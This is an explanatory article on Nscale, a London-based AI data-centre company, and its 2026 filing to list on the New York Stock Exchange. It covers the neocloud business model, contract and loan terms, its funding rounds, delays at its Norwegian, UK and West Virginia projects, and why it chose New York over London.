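# Nscale's 2026 filing for a New York Stock Exchange listing

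## What Nscale sells and what filing for a listing means

Nscale is a London-based company that builds data centres and rents out the AI chips inside them. On 18 September 2026 it filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, to sell shares to the public for the first time and list them on the New York Stock Exchange under the ticker NSCL. The company reported a net loss of $1.02 billion on revenue of $140.6 million for the first half of 2026 (Rijo, *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months*, 2026). It also reported $103.4 billion of signed customer contracts, most of them for capacity it has not yet built. Nscale had planned to list before the end of 2026. By early December, people familiar with its plans expected a listing in the first quarter of 2027 instead, most likely in March, according to a report on the Chinese financial portal 东方财富网, *Nscale被曝推迟IPO至明年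 446亿美元Anthropic合同交付面临融资考验* (2026).

Nscale is a neocloud, a company whose main business is renting out AI chips in data centres. The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), mostly from Nvidia, and AI developers train and run their models on them. A single GPU is little use for a large model, so customers rent clusters of thousands of GPUs wired together to work as one machine, along with the power and cooling. The industry measures the size of a data centre in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW) because electricity, more than floor space, limits how many chips a building can hold.

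### How the business works

The work starts with securing land and, above all, power. A developer can buy a field in weeks and then wait years for a grid connection. Nscale planned to open its £2 billion Essex project in 2027, but the site still lacked its 90 MW connection in July 2026, and the power will reportedly arrive too late for that date (Pratty, 2026, *Nscale’s £2bn UK data centre hit by grid delays*). Data Centre Review's *Nscale reportedly targeting $3bn US IPO* cites Essex as a project that financing alone cannot speed up. Nscale has been talking to Bloom Energy, a Californian maker of fuel cells, about another way to generate electricity for the site. The alternative to waiting for the grid is to generate power on site. In March 2026 Nscale agreed to buy the Monarch campus in West Virginia, where Nscale (2026) estimates that a microgrid (a private power system) could eventually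 supply more than 8 GW.

A neocloud can build its data centres or lease them, and Nscale does both. Four of the five facilities it had running in September were colocation buildings that it shares with other organisations, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal*. Where Nscale builds, it also pays for infrastructure that no single customer rents, such as substations, cooling plant and roads. Data Centre Review reported that it committed €695 million in Portugal to shared infrastructure and a second building of 200 MW.

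Then Nscale buys the GPUs, which in an AI data centre usually cost more than the building around them, and connects them with high-speed networking. Engineers test the cluster and the customer inspects it before the contract term starts. Under one of Nscale's agreements with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, the service term for each batch of capacity begins once Anthropic accepts it, as EconoTimes reported in *Nscale Filing Puts $103.4 Billion in Active and Contracted TCV* (2026).

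Unless a customer pays in advance, a neocloud has to cover nearly every large cost before it receives its first payment: the land, the power connection, the construction, the chips, the network, and the interest on whatever it borrowed to buy them. During that time it can hold enormous contracts and collect very little money. Afterwards it pays for electricity, staff, repairs and debt. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic signed up for about 460 MW at Monarch for six years, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain’s Nscale*. Nscale has to raise at least $30 billion to build the data centre, 东方财富网 reported, and the first power should arrive in the first half of 2028, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Touts $103 Billion Contract Book Ahead of IPO*.

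### Neither a general cloud nor a landlord

Amazon, Microsoft and Google also rent out GPUs, but they sell many other products, including storage, databases, ordinary computing and software, to a vast number of customers. They can use the profits from those products to help pay for a new data centre. A neocloud has one main product and often only a few very large customers. It borrows to build, and it cannot easily absorb the loss of a customer.

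The landlord, at the other end, supplies a building with power and cooling and leaves the computers to the tenant. Csquare, a Dallas company that owns and operates 64 data centre sites, is closer to this model. It filed for a US listing in June 2026, reporting a net loss of $66 million on revenue of $270.5 million for the first quarter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Brookfield-Backed Data Center Firm Csquare Files for US IPO* (2026). A landlord's main asset is a building that lasts for decades, while a neocloud also owns the chips, which lose value each time Nvidia brings out a faster generation. The neocloud can charge far more per megawatt than the landlord, but it bears the loss if the chips lose value too quickly or stand idle after the first contract ends.

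Nscale tells investors that it does more of this work itself than its rivals do. *Nscale wants a $51bn US IPO*, published by The Next Web, describes the company as owning the power, the buildings, the chips and now the software. That description fits Monarch as planned better than it fits Nscale today, because four of Nscale's five working facilities are shared buildings.

Anthropic and Microsoft rent mostly to save time, even though the neocloud has to cover its own costs and make a profit on top. Nscale cites long development timelines and the shortage of reliable, large-scale power as constraints on AI infrastructure, EconoTimes reported. A customer that needs chips in 2028 and has no site with power today may not be able to build one in time, whatever its budget. Renting also spreads a huge upfront payment over years and leaves the construction risk and much of the debt with somebody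 else. These are strong reasons for Anthropic, whose business is making models.

Microsoft is a more surprising customer, since it builds data centres on a far larger scale than Nscale does. It rents to cover the gap between what its own sites can supply and what its customers want, and the size of that gap is hard to predict. Todorova, writing for Leverage Shares, a seller of investment products, says that in the optimistic case demand grows so fast that even the biggest cloud companies need outside capacity. In the pessimistic case, the big companies build faster than expected and Nscale has too little work for its expensive GPUs. There is already some evidence that this demand can vanish. Microsoft and Google both considered the capacity that Anthropic later took, but passed after reviewing their own building plans, according to a Semafor report relayed by the Japanese news site TechFeed.

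### Contracts and loans in one example

Four terms come up often in Nscale's finances, and an invented example illustrates them all. Suppose a neocloud called Fenmark agrees to supply a cluster for five years at $20 million a year.

On the day it signs, Fenmark can report a **total contract value** of $100 million, which is what the customer would pay over the life of the contract if Fenmark delivered all the capacity. Its revenue that day is zero. The Next Web noted that Nscale's multi-year computing deals likewise count in full at signing, which may be years before any chips are switched on. EconoTimes reported that, by Nscale's own figures, only about $2.6 billion of the $103.4 billion was "active" at the end of August.

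Fenmark's deal is a **take-or-pay contract**, so the customer pays for delivered capacity whether or not it uses it. If half the cluster sits idle in the second year, the customer still owes $20 million. This protects Fenmark if the customer changes its mind, but not if Fenmark delivers late. If delivery is a year behind schedule, the customer owes nothing during that year. The contract also gives Fenmark little protection if the customer runs out of money.

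The chips cost $50 million, which Fenmark does not have. A lender provides $40 million through a **GPU-backed loan**, which is secured by the chips and usually repaid from the customer's payments. At 10 per cent interest over five years, equal annual instalments are about $10.6 million. That leaves $9.4 million of each year's $20 million for electricity, the building, staff, other debts and any profit. If Fenmark draws the whole loan at the start and then opens a year late, it accrues $4 million of interest with no income to cover it.

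In February 2026, Nscale took out a $1.4 billion loan of this type to buy GPUs for several customer contracts, according to Milbank (2026), the law firm that advised it. Nscale draws the money in stages as it installs the hardware, which reduces the interest it pays on chips that have not arrived. The contracts matter to the lenders as much as the chips do, since selling the GPUs second-hand may not raise enough to repay the debt. Nscale's customers had already signed, City AM reported in *Nscale bags $1.4bn loan as AI infrastructure shifts to private credit*.

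Fenmark is still $10 million short, so it sells a **convertible note**, a loan that can turn into shares on agreed terms, here at $50 a share. If the shares later reach $80, the holder converts the note into 200,000 shares worth $16 million, and the existing owners own a smaller part of the company. If the shares are at $30, the holder keeps the note as ordinary debt and expects the $10 million back with interest.

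Convertible notes can also make a company record a loss when it hasn't paid out any cash. If Fenmark carries its $10 million note at market value and its shares rise to $80, the note is worth roughly $16 million, and Fenmark has to record a fair-value loss of about $6 million. Nscale announced $3.36 billion of convertible notes a week after its public filing, EconoTimes reported, including $1 billion that it expected from Nvidia.

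### The steps of a US listing

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the public. In the United States, a company usually starts by sending the SEC a confidential draft of its registration statement, which it then revises in response to questions from the SEC's staff. The staff check whether the disclosure is complete, not whether the shares are a good investment. Nscale submitted its first draft on 17 February 2026 and amended versions in May, June and August, according to Rijo.

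The company then files the document publicly as a Form S-1, which consists mainly of the prospectus for investors. Nscale did so on 18 September, seven months after its first draft. The electric-aircraft maker Beta took eleven weeks in 2025, based on the dates in its *SEC filings*. A public S-1 states that a company intends to list but does not commit it to doing so, and the company can still wait or withdraw the filing.

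A company then files amended versions (S-1/A) that answer further SEC questions and add newer financial results. US rules limit how old the accounts in a prospectus may be, so to list in March 2027, Nscale would normally have to add audited results for all of 2026.

When the company and its banks think investors are ready, they file an amendment with the number of shares on offer and a price range. Outsiders can then work out for the first time what valuation the company is seeking. For example, Nuclea Energy, a developer of small nuclear reactors, proposed in April 2026 to sell 5.6 million shares at $8 to $10 each, which would have valued the whole company at $354 million at the $9 midpoint, according to Renaissance Capital's *Nuclear microreactor developer Nuclea Energy files for a $50 million US IPO* (2026). That implies about 39 million shares in all, so Nuclea was offering the public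 roughly a seventh of the company.

Next, executives spend a week or two presenting to fund managers on the roadshow. A company that began with a confidential draft must wait at least 15 days after its public filing to start these presentations. Meanwhile, the banks collect orders, recording how many shares each fund wants and at what price. Goldman Sachs, J.P. Morgan and Morgan Stanley lead this work for Nscale. If orders are weak, the company can cut the price, sell fewer shares or call off the sale.

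The company and its banks normally set the share price on the evening before trading starts, once the SEC has declared the registration effective. Investors who receive shares in the offering all pay that price. The next morning the shares open on the exchange, where buyers and sellers set the price. Nscale expects its directors, executives and nearly all its other existing shareholders to agree not to sell for 180 days, Rijo reported.

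Nscale's November amendment to its filing added estimates for the first nine months of the year but still left the price range and the number of shares blank, as EconoTimes reported in *Nscale Estimates Revenue at 14 Times Year-Earlier Level in IPO Filing* (2026). The company therefore has no public market value yet. Its often-cited $14.6 billion valuation comes from a private funding round in March 2026, and the $30 billion figure in an autumn memo to staff from Josh Payne, its founder and chief executive, was a target.

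## 2024 to March 2026: from a bitcoin-mining company to a $14.6 billion valuation

Nscale began inside Arkon Energy, a bitcoin-mining company based in Melbourne. Arkon's founder, Josh Payne, is an Australian who once worked in coal mining. According to a profile by Duke, he later sold protein supplements online and then ran a recruitment site for construction workers, which introduced him to large infrastructure projects and the energy markets behind them. He set up Arkon to mine bitcoin using cheap hydroelectric power.

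In December 2023, according to Computer Weekly's *Nscale explained*, Payne announced that Arkon had raised $110 million to triple its American capacity to 300 MW and help it start an AI cloud service at a data centre it already had in Norway. *Nscale Secures $155M Series A to Fund Expansion in Europe, North America* (Velazquez, 2024) reports that Nscale dates its own first funding, a $30 million seed round, to the same month. Payne and Nathan Townsend, his co-founder at Arkon, did not incorporate Nscale in Britain until 29 May 2024.

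Arkon was meanwhile trying to list on the Amsterdam stock exchange by merging with a shell company, BM3EAC. The two companies opened talks in February 2024 and gave up that November, Computer Weekly reported. Nscale's New York filing is therefore Payne's second attempt to take a company public in under three years.

### Why a miner's power sites suited AI

Bitcoin miners run specialised computers that make enormous numbers of guesses at the answer to a mathematical puzzle, and whoever finds an answer first earns new coins. Miners use much the same machines, so the one with the cheapest electricity tends to make the most money. That pushed the industry towards places with more power than local people can use, such as northern Norway.

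A miner that has done this for a few years owns land, transformers and a working grid connection, so an AI company that takes over the site can skip the long wait for power. Distance from big cities also matters little, because training an AI model takes weeks or months and a few extra milliseconds of delay between the chips and the engineers make no difference.

The rest of a mining site is much less useful for AI. Mining machines can do almost nothing but mine, so the operator has to buy GPUs. A miner can switch off for an hour when electricity gets expensive and lose only that hour's coins, whereas a failure in one part of a GPU cluster can interrupt a training run across thousands of chips. AI customers therefore expect backup power, heavy-duty cooling and very fast networking, none of which mining machines need.

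Nscale converted some of the Norwegian mining facilities into data centres, according to NotLtd's *Crypto entrepreneur raises £750m for Britain's biggest AI data centre*. In mid-2024 it also bought Kontena, a maker of modular data centres. Kontena's prefabricated units can arrive within months, while a fixed building takes two to three years, according to Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding*. Nscale used modular units at Glomfjord, its hydroelectric site in Norway. The site had 30 MW in March 2026, with 60 MW planned. By October it was six months behind schedule, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale's Active Contract Value Trails Contract Total as Norway Site Slips* (2026).

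### The funding rounds

Private companies usually sell new shares in rounds that they label by letter. Nscale's rounds grew very quickly.

| Announced | Round | Amount | Led by | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 December 2024 | Series A | $155 million | Sandton Capital Partners | Not published |
| 25 September 2025 | Series B | $1.1 billion | Aker | About $3.1 billion, implied by the price of Aker's stake |
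| 1 October 2025 | Pre-Series C SAFE | $433 million | No leader named; backers included Blue Owl, Dell, Nvidia and Nokia | Not published |
| 9 March 2026 | Series C | $2 billion, including the $433 million | Aker and 8090 Industries | $14.6 billion, a private-round price |

The Series A investors already knew Nscale well. UKTN (2024) reported that they included Kestrel 0x1, whose general partner, Philippe Sachs, was Nscale's chairman. Sandton co-founder Rael Nurick, who later sat on Nscale's board, said his firm was doubling down on an existing investment. Nscale said at the time that its pipeline of sites had grown from 300 MW to 1.3 GW since May, but it planned to develop only 120 MW of that in 2025.

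The Series B brought in larger and better-known investors, including Fidelity, Point72 and Blue Owl, along with Dell, Nokia and Nvidia, which all sell data-centre equipment (Nscale, 2025). A week later, many of the same investors put in another $433 million through a SAFE (Nscale, 2025). Under a SAFE, or "simple agreement for future equity", the investor pays now and receives shares later, normally at the next round. Those shares formed part of the Series C, so the $433 million is included in both the SAFE and Series C announcements, and adding the two totals counts it twice. Without it, the Series C raised a little under $1.6 billion of new money.

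Nscale's valuation rose almost fivefold in less than six months, but the price of each share must have risen by less. The $14.6 billion is a "post-money" figure, which includes the cash that investors had just put in. Nscale was also issuing shares to take over a large Norwegian joint venture. The valuation was still remarkable for a company that had yet to open any of its big announced campuses. Nscale filed its 2024 accounts on 9 March 2026, the day it announced the round, according to *NSCALE GLOBAL HOLDINGS LIMITED* at Companies House, the British company register.

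### Aker's land and Aker's shares

Aker is a Norwegian investment company, founded in 1841, whose businesses range from industrial software to krill. According to *This Former Coal Miner Messaged a CEO on LinkedIn* (Sheridan, 2026), its partnership with Nscale began when Payne sent a LinkedIn message to Aker's chief executive, Øyvind Eriksen, whom he did not know.

Aker controlled nine companies that owned possible data-centre sites in northern Norway, but it had no data-centre business of its own, according to Aker Narvik Holding and Nscale's *Simplified notification of a concentration* (2025), a filing to the Norwegian competition authority. Nscale was already renting out GPUs and needed somewhere to put many more of them. In 2025 they agreed to set up a 50-50 joint venture to develop a campus at Kvandal, outside Narvik.

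Aker (2025) told the Oslo stock exchange that it had also contributed $285 million to Nscale's Series B in return for a 9.3 per cent stake. The percentage is "fully diluted", meaning that it counts options and other rights to shares as existing shares. Dividing $285 million by 9.3 per cent gives the valuation of about $3.1 billion in the table. The contribution consisted of cash and land near Narvik, which passed to the joint venture, and Aker gave only their combined value. So the $1.1 billion that Nscale announced probably included land, at a value the two companies had agreed.

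Under the deal, Aker's stake could rise to 12.2 per cent through an earn-out, a promise of more shares later. Aker could also swap its half of the joint venture for Nscale shares at a future IPO.

Nscale and Aker settled the joint venture and the earn-out in March 2026, before any IPO. Aker invested another $350 million in cash, transferred its half of the joint venture to Nscale and received the earn-out in full. According to Aker (2026), this would raise its stake to about 23.9 per cent fully diluted, or 27.3 per cent of the shares in issue, and make it the largest shareholder. At the Series C price, that stake was worth about $3.5 billion. The deal gave Nscale full ownership of the Narvik campus. It also meant that investors reading a prospectus would not have to guess how many shares Aker might receive on listing. All three parts of the deal were complete by 27 March, Aker (2026) reported.

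### Stargate Norway

Narvik's attraction is cheap electricity. The region has more hydropower than its small population uses, and the power lines out of the area can't carry all the surplus, so prices stay low. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* (2026), an entry in the research group's directory of AI data centres, puts the cost at 4 to 5 cents a unit, compared with up to 10 cents elsewhere in Europe.

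On 31 July 2025 Nscale, Aker and OpenAI announced that they would build Stargate Norway there. They aimed for 100,000 Nvidia GPUs by the end of 2026 and 230 MW of capacity, with another 290 MW to follow. Nscale and Aker had committed only about $1 billion, for a first phase of 20 MW, and further phases depended on signing customers (Nscale, 2025). At the same ratio of power to GPUs, 20 MW would serve fewer than 9,000.

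OpenAI's own commitment was even vaguer. In *Introducing Stargate Norway*, OpenAI only expressed interest, writing that it "welcomes the opportunity to be an initial offtaker" (a customer that agrees to take a project's output). Many people nevertheless took OpenAI to be the anchor customer, including Bloomberg, which used that phrase in *UK's Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025).

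OpenAI had wanted roughly half of the campus but failed to close a deal with Nscale, Quartz (2026) reported. Microsoft, which had already committed $6.2 billion at Narvik, took the capacity instead in April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). Its new agreement covers more than 30,000 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, which Nscale (2026) expects to deliver in 2027. OpenAI may still use the site, because it now plans to rent capacity there through Microsoft, as Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap* reported. This was a fairly good outcome for Nscale, because although it lost a well-known potential customer, it gained more business from one that is much better able to pay.

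Construction is under way but behind schedule. Epoch AI studied satellite images from 5 July 2026 and concluded that none of the buildings was operating, although the cooling on the first looked complete. It expected two buildings, with a combined 92 MW, to be running by the end of the year.

The Norwegian article *Nscale kjøper amerikansk KI-selskap* (Mehammer, 2026) gives a later start-up date for the campus, 2027. The building contractor, Hent, has contracts for three buildings with a combined 100 MW and plans to finish them that year, according to *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* (Fenstad, 2026). In late November, one of Nvidia's partners in northern Norway was still preparing to install Nvidia processors, according to *Nvidia's Grip on Nordic AI* (Teige, 2026), which appears to concern Narvik.

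The first building might still open in December, but the original target is out of reach. At the end of August, Nscale had about 25,000 GPUs active across all its sites, a quarter of the number it had planned for Norway alone.

### Stargate UK and Loughton

Nscale's British projects have gone worse. In January 2025 the company said it would invest $2.5 billion in British data centres over three years, starting with a site it had bought at Loughton in Essex. That month the government described Nscale as one of "our leading home-grown success stories". Computer Weekly questioned the label because the company was eight months old, most of its directors lived abroad and most of its data-centre capacity was in Norway.

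Both big British announcements came on 16 September 2025, nine days before the Series B. One was Stargate UK, a partnership with OpenAI and Nvidia to run OpenAI's models on computers inside Britain, for users such as public services and banks that may need to keep their data in the country. OpenAI said in *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) that it would "explore" taking up to 8,000 GPUs in the first quarter of 2026 and perhaps 31,000 over time. The only site it named was Cobalt Park in north-east England, which has about 35 MW of data-centre capacity, according to Computer Weekly. At Narvik's ratio of power to chips, 31,000 GPUs would need about 70 MW, so reaching that number depended on sites that the partners had yet to name or expand.

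OpenAI paused Stargate UK on 9 April 2026. It said it would go ahead when conditions "such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). High British electricity prices make this explanation plausible, but it can't be complete. Bloomberg noted that OpenAI was also cutting its spending plans ahead of its own stock-market listing, and within a week it emerged that OpenAI had not closed its deal in Narvik either, where power is cheap. The Decoder's *OpenAI's European Stargate plans shrink as Microsoft and Google take over capacity*, citing Bloomberg, reported that Google was to take over Nscale's London data centre.

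In the other announcement, Nscale and Microsoft said they would build the UK's largest AI supercomputer in Loughton. It would start with 23,040 Nvidia GPUs, according to press coverage collected by Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist. Nscale planned to open the campus in late 2026 with 50 MW, rising to 90 MW. When it announced its Series C in March, it still gave the fourth quarter of 2026 as the opening date, but by July the date had moved to 2027. According to Ingham (2026), in *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre*, Microsoft has since pulled out and grid power has been delayed to the 2030s, though Nscale says it remains committed.

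By late 2026, none of the three projects had delivered what its announcement described. Series B investors could not have known that, since the announcements were only days or weeks old when they invested. The delays were easier to foresee by the Series C, but Nscale also had much more business from Microsoft to show investors.

### Buying Monarch

A week after announcing the Series C, Nscale agreed to buy American Intelligence & Power Corporation (AIPCorp), the developer of the Monarch campus in Mason County, West Virginia. AIPCorp held rights to acquire 2,250 acres but did not own the whole site outright, according to Aker's *Nscale to acquire American Intelligence & Power Corporation* (16 March 2026). Nscale also took on AIPCorp's staff, who now form the core of a new energy division in Houston.

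Nscale agreed to pay in cash and shares but did not announce a price. Aker said in its notice that it expected the purchase to reduce its fully diluted stake from 23.9 to 22.7 per cent. If nothing else changed the share count, the sellers received shares equal to about 5 per cent of the enlarged company, worth roughly $800 million at the Series C price.

When Nscale announced the purchase, it disclosed that 8090 Industries was one of AIPCorp's two sponsors. 8090 Industries had also just co-led Nscale's Series C, so it was helping to set the value of Nscale's shares at about the time AIPCorp was agreeing to accept some of them as payment. This overlap doesn't make the price wrong, and Nscale and AIPCorp each had their own bankers, but it gives new shareholders a reason to want to know what Nscale paid.

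Nscale built its name on hydropower in Norway, but Monarch's microgrid in West Virginia will run on natural gas. Large power-plant equipment has waiting lists of several years, so Nscale plans to link roughly 1,000 smaller Caterpillar generators and feed them from two nearby pipelines, according to The Information. It aims to have 2 GW by the first half of 2028 and 8 GW by 2031. On the day of the purchase, Nscale announced a letter of intent with Microsoft for 1.35 GW of computing capacity at Monarch. Such letters normally do not oblige the customer to buy.

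### The new directors

Nscale announced three new directors with the Series C and said what each would contribute (Nscale, 2026). Sheryl Sandberg, formerly chief operating officer of Meta and before that an early executive at Google, would bring experience of running a company that grows very fast. The Next Web reported her saying that Nscale and Payne remind her of the early days of Facebook. Susan Decker, a former president of Yahoo who sits on the boards of Costco and Berkshire Hathaway, would bring knowledge of finance and corporate governance. Nick Clegg, formerly Britain's deputy prime minister and then Meta's president of global affairs, would bring an understanding of governments and regulation.

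They joined Payne, Eriksen, Nurick and Jacob Leschly. According to the company register, they were appointed on 25 February 2026, eight days after Nscale sent its first confidential draft to the SEC. Three directors left that day, including Sachs, who had been chairman at the time of the Series A. Townsend had left in October 2025, on the day Eriksen joined, leaving Payne as the only one of the two founders on the board.

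## February to September 2026: preparing the listing and choosing New York over London

In October 2025, well before the new directors arrived, Payne told the Financial Times that Nscale had "public market ambitions" and might act on them late in 2026, according to Newsio's *Nscale eyes IPO amid fresh $14 billion deal with Microsoft* (2025). He spoke when Nscale announced a $14 billion expansion of its business with Microsoft. A spokesperson declined to name an exchange. On 22 December, a holding company called Nscale Limited was registered in England and Wales, according to CorpSignals' *Nscale Limited*. It filed in New York nine months later.

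### The banks and the timetable

On 3 February, Wang and Vinn (2026) reported in *Nvidia-backed UK AI firm Nscale hires banks for IPO, sources say* that Nscale had hired Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan to prepare the IPO but had not set a date. Nscale and both banks declined to comment. The banks were already helping Nscale with its $2 billion private round, which probably gave them a good idea of who might buy shares at the IPO.

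Nscale submitted its first drafts to the SEC confidentially, so most of what outsiders knew that spring and summer came from leaks to Bloomberg. In early August, the leaks suggested that Nscale could list as early as September, though The Next Web warned that the listing could be delayed.

By the public filing in September, Morgan Stanley had joined the other two as a lead bank. *AI数据中心公司Nscale公开递交美股IPO申请，英伟达持股超5%* (杨, 2026) puts the number of additional banks at 19, while 24/7 Wall St. (2026), in *NSCALE files S-1 for NYSE listing*, puts it at 20. That is a lot of banks for a sale of about $3 billion. One likely reason is that Nscale borrows heavily, and banks that lend to a company often expect a share of its IPO fees. The market also looked welcoming, since IPOs had raised $161.4 billion by mid-September, the most since 2021 (杨, 2026).

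### Buying Anyscale

In July Nscale agreed to buy Anyscale, a San Francisco software company, for about $1.65 billion. Anyscale sells a commercial version of Ray, a free, open-source tool for running AI work on large clusters. Ray splits a job into smaller tasks, sends them to available machines and reruns any that fail. The paid version is easier to use and helps engineers monitor their clusters, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI data center builder Nscale reportedly seeking $3B IPO* (2026).

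The purchase fills a gap in Nscale's software, according to 证券时报's *英伟达投的AI算力公司，冲刺美股IPO* (2026), an article from a Chinese financial newspaper. A customer that rents plain GPUs can compare neoclouds on price and leave when the contract ends. Leaving is harder if its engineers have built their work around Nscale's software. The deal also helps Nscale's pitch to investors, who usually pay more for software revenue than for the same amount of rental revenue.

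Anyscale was expensive, though, at about 11 per cent of Nscale's March valuation and slightly more than the new money in its Series C. Microsoft and Anthropic, which account for 85 per cent of Nscale's total contract value according to 证券时报, have plenty of engineers who can manage a cluster themselves. Anyscale should therefore matter more for winning smaller customers than for the contracts Nscale already has. But smaller customers could also take the free version of Ray to another cloud.

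### The fundraising and valuation targets

In August Nscale was telling potential investors that it had about $51 billion of signed contracts. Bloomberg reported on 21 August that the company hoped to raise up to $3 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Nscale Targets $3 Billion IPO as AI Data Center Demand Soars* (2026). SiliconANGLE noted that Bloomberg's sources did not give a valuation.

Two weeks later the contract figure had doubled to roughly $103 billion. Most of the increase came from Anthropic's $45 billion deal, according to The Next Web's *AI cloud firm Nscale seeking $3.5B in pre-IPO financing* (2026). Other agreements made up the remaining $7 billion or so. Nscale was also negotiating to raise up to $3.5 billion before the IPO, including $1.5 billion of convertible notes led by the hedge fund Third Point and about $2 billion from Nvidia. It was therefore seeking more money before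 the listing than from it, which made it less dependent on selling shares by a particular date.

Reports around the filing put the target valuation at up to $35 billion, above the $30 billion in Payne's memo and 2.4 times the valuation in Nscale's March private round. If the $35 billion includes the new money, $3 billion would buy about 8.6 per cent of the company, compared with 10 per cent at $30 billion. FT Alphaville, the Financial Times's markets blog, thought $35 billion looked heroic, according to The Week's *Nscale's $35bn IPO* (2026).

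Even the full $3 billion would cover at most a tenth of the cost of the data centre that Nscale has to build for Anthropic. The IPO makes more sense as a first step, because once its shares trade publicly, Nscale can sell more of them, issue convertible notes, or use shares to buy other companies. These later uses are directly relevant to where it should list.

### What Nscale's side has said

An unnamed source close to the company gave the fullest explanation for choosing New York in Koopman (2026), *Nscale vows stay in UK despite £35bn US stock market listing*. (The pound sign in that headline should be a dollar sign.) The source said that the United States has more capital available and more investors who specialise in AI infrastructure. The source added that the decision was not a judgement on London and that London remains attractive for companies with different funding needs.

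Koopman reported that Nscale intends to keep its headquarters and its ultimate parent company in Britain, where it has created 400 to 500 jobs. In 2025, Payne called London "a natural anchor" for his plans, according to BusinessCloud, but he was talking about access to customers, partners and policymakers, not stock exchanges.

Nscale has good reason to be polite about London, because it presents itself to European governments as a British supplier and needs help with planning and power in the UK. The source may have left out less tactful reasons for choosing New York, such as a hope for a higher price, but any explanation beyond capital and specialist investors is an inference.

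### Is there enough money in London?

London has little recent experience with IPOs of Nscale's size. From the start of 2023 to October 2026 it had only 11 IPOs above £100 million, with a total value of £6 billion, according to figures from the investment bank Peel Hunt cited in Norman (2026), *London Stock Exchange faces 'material depopulation'*. Nscale's $3 billion, a little over £2 billion, would equal more than a third of that total if it measures the money raised. If the total instead measures what the companies were worth, Nscale at $35 billion would be worth about four times as much as all 11 together.

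In October, after Nscale had filed, the payments company Airtel Money listed in London at a valuation of £5.3 billion, about a fifth of what Nscale was aiming for. It was London's biggest listing in five years. Companies that joined London's Main Market between 2018 and mid-2025 were worth $873 million on average, compared with $4.1 billion on the New York Stock Exchange, according to *London Calling*, a guide to listing in London by the law firm Bird & Bird. Nscale would be unusually large for a new listing on either exchange, but much more so in London.

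London might still have been able to raise $3 billion. Glencore, a mining company worth about £35 billion according to The Independent, trades there and raised about $10 billion when it listed in London and Hong Kong in 2011. American funds can buy London shares too. The bigger difficulty would have come after the listing, because Nscale will probably have to raise money from shareholders repeatedly.

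The argument about specialist investors is stronger. CoreWeave and Nebius, the two neoclouds that investors are most likely to compare with Nscale, already trade in New York. In late September they were worth about $48.3 billion and $64.5 billion, according to 证券时报. Nebius is based in Amsterdam, so American investors are also used to a European neocloud. London has no comparable listing of that size. To value Nscale, a fund manager needs a view on how quickly GPUs lose value and how often data centres open late, and anyone who has studied CoreWeave will already have one.

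CoreWeave's shares also give Nscale's owners reason for optimism. CoreWeave listed in March 2025 at a value of about $23 billion, which had roughly doubled by early 2026, according to Wang and Vinn. But investors who know the business can be harder to impress. CoreWeave had to cut the price and size of its offering, and raised about $1.5 billion, Data Centre Review reported.

### Would New York pay more?

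Many British executives think a company can get a higher valuation by listing in New York. Vishal Marria, who runs the British AI company Quantexa, cited that chance as well as deeper capital when he spoke to Crowley, in *British data group Quantexa exploring UK or US IPO*. American shares tend to cost more relative to profits than British ones, but the American market contains many more fast-growing technology companies. The gap between the averages is therefore weak evidence of what a single company would gain by choosing New York.

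Glencore considered moving its main listing but decided to stay in London. Its chief executive, Gary Nagle, called the scale and depth of American capital markets "unrivalled" but did not think a move would add value at the time, The Independent reported. A neocloud might gain more than a miner, since its closest competitors trade in New York. Nscale's source did not mention valuation, though, and in the last months of 2026 investors were suggesting lower prices than Nscale wanted, even though it had chosen New York.

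### Index membership

Funds that track an index have to buy the shares in it, so a company that joins a major index gains many automatic buyers. Glencore decided to stay in London in large part because it was unsure whether it would get into the S&P 500, according to The Independent.

For Nscale this argument favours London, at least for the first few years. The S&P 500 has traditionally admitted only companies that made a profit over the previous four quarters, and Nscale lost more than $1 billion in six months. Its British parent could be another obstacle. The FTSE 100 has no profit requirement, and a valuation of $30 billion or more would have made Nscale one of its larger companies, so Nscale could probably have joined soon after listing in London. Nscale may still hope to enter American indices later, but that cannot explain much of its choice in 2026.

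### American customers and sites

Nscale's business was moving towards the United States throughout these months. Its two main customers are American, and it has another large site in Texas besides Monarch. Data Centre Review expected most of the IPO money to go to the United States. Nscale's Washington lobbyists registered to represent it on 23 April, about five weeks after it agreed to buy Monarch, according to FGS Global's *Lobbying Registration* (2026).

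This makes an American listing unsurprising but not necessary. Many of London's biggest companies earn most of their money abroad, and Microsoft will pay Nscale for GPUs in Norway wherever the shares trade. The American sites matter mainly because they make the company easier for American investors to understand, and because much of the next round of funding will be spent there.

### Stamp duty

Britain normally charges 0.5 per cent stamp duty on purchases of shares in British companies. Someone who buys £10,000 of shares pays £50 in duty, and the cost adds up for funds that trade often. The company does not pay the tax, but investors may offer slightly less for shares that cost more to trade.

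Companies can avoid stamp duty without leaving Britain. AstraZeneca, which is based in Cambridge, listed its ordinary shares directly in New York in February 2026, and buyers no longer pay the tax even when they trade the shares in London. *LSE draws up 'worst case scenario' US listing flight risk* (Harris-Davison, 2026) describes London Stock Exchange analysis that found up to 20 FTSE 100 companies could follow in a worst case, costing the Treasury £2 billion. Nscale also plans to list ordinary shares, according to Telecompaper's *Nscale sets co-ordinates for IPO in New York*.

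Stamp duty is nevertheless a weak explanation for Nscale's choice. Investors do not pay it on new shares issued in an IPO, and in November 2025 the government exempted newly listed companies from it for their first three years. If Nscale had listed in London, trading in its shares would have been exempt until about 2029.

### An English company on an American form

Nscale (2026) announced that it had filed on Form S-1, the form that American companies use. Most foreign companies use Form F-1 instead, because the SEC has lighter requirements for "foreign private issuers", which can use international accounting standards and do not have to publish full quarterly reports.

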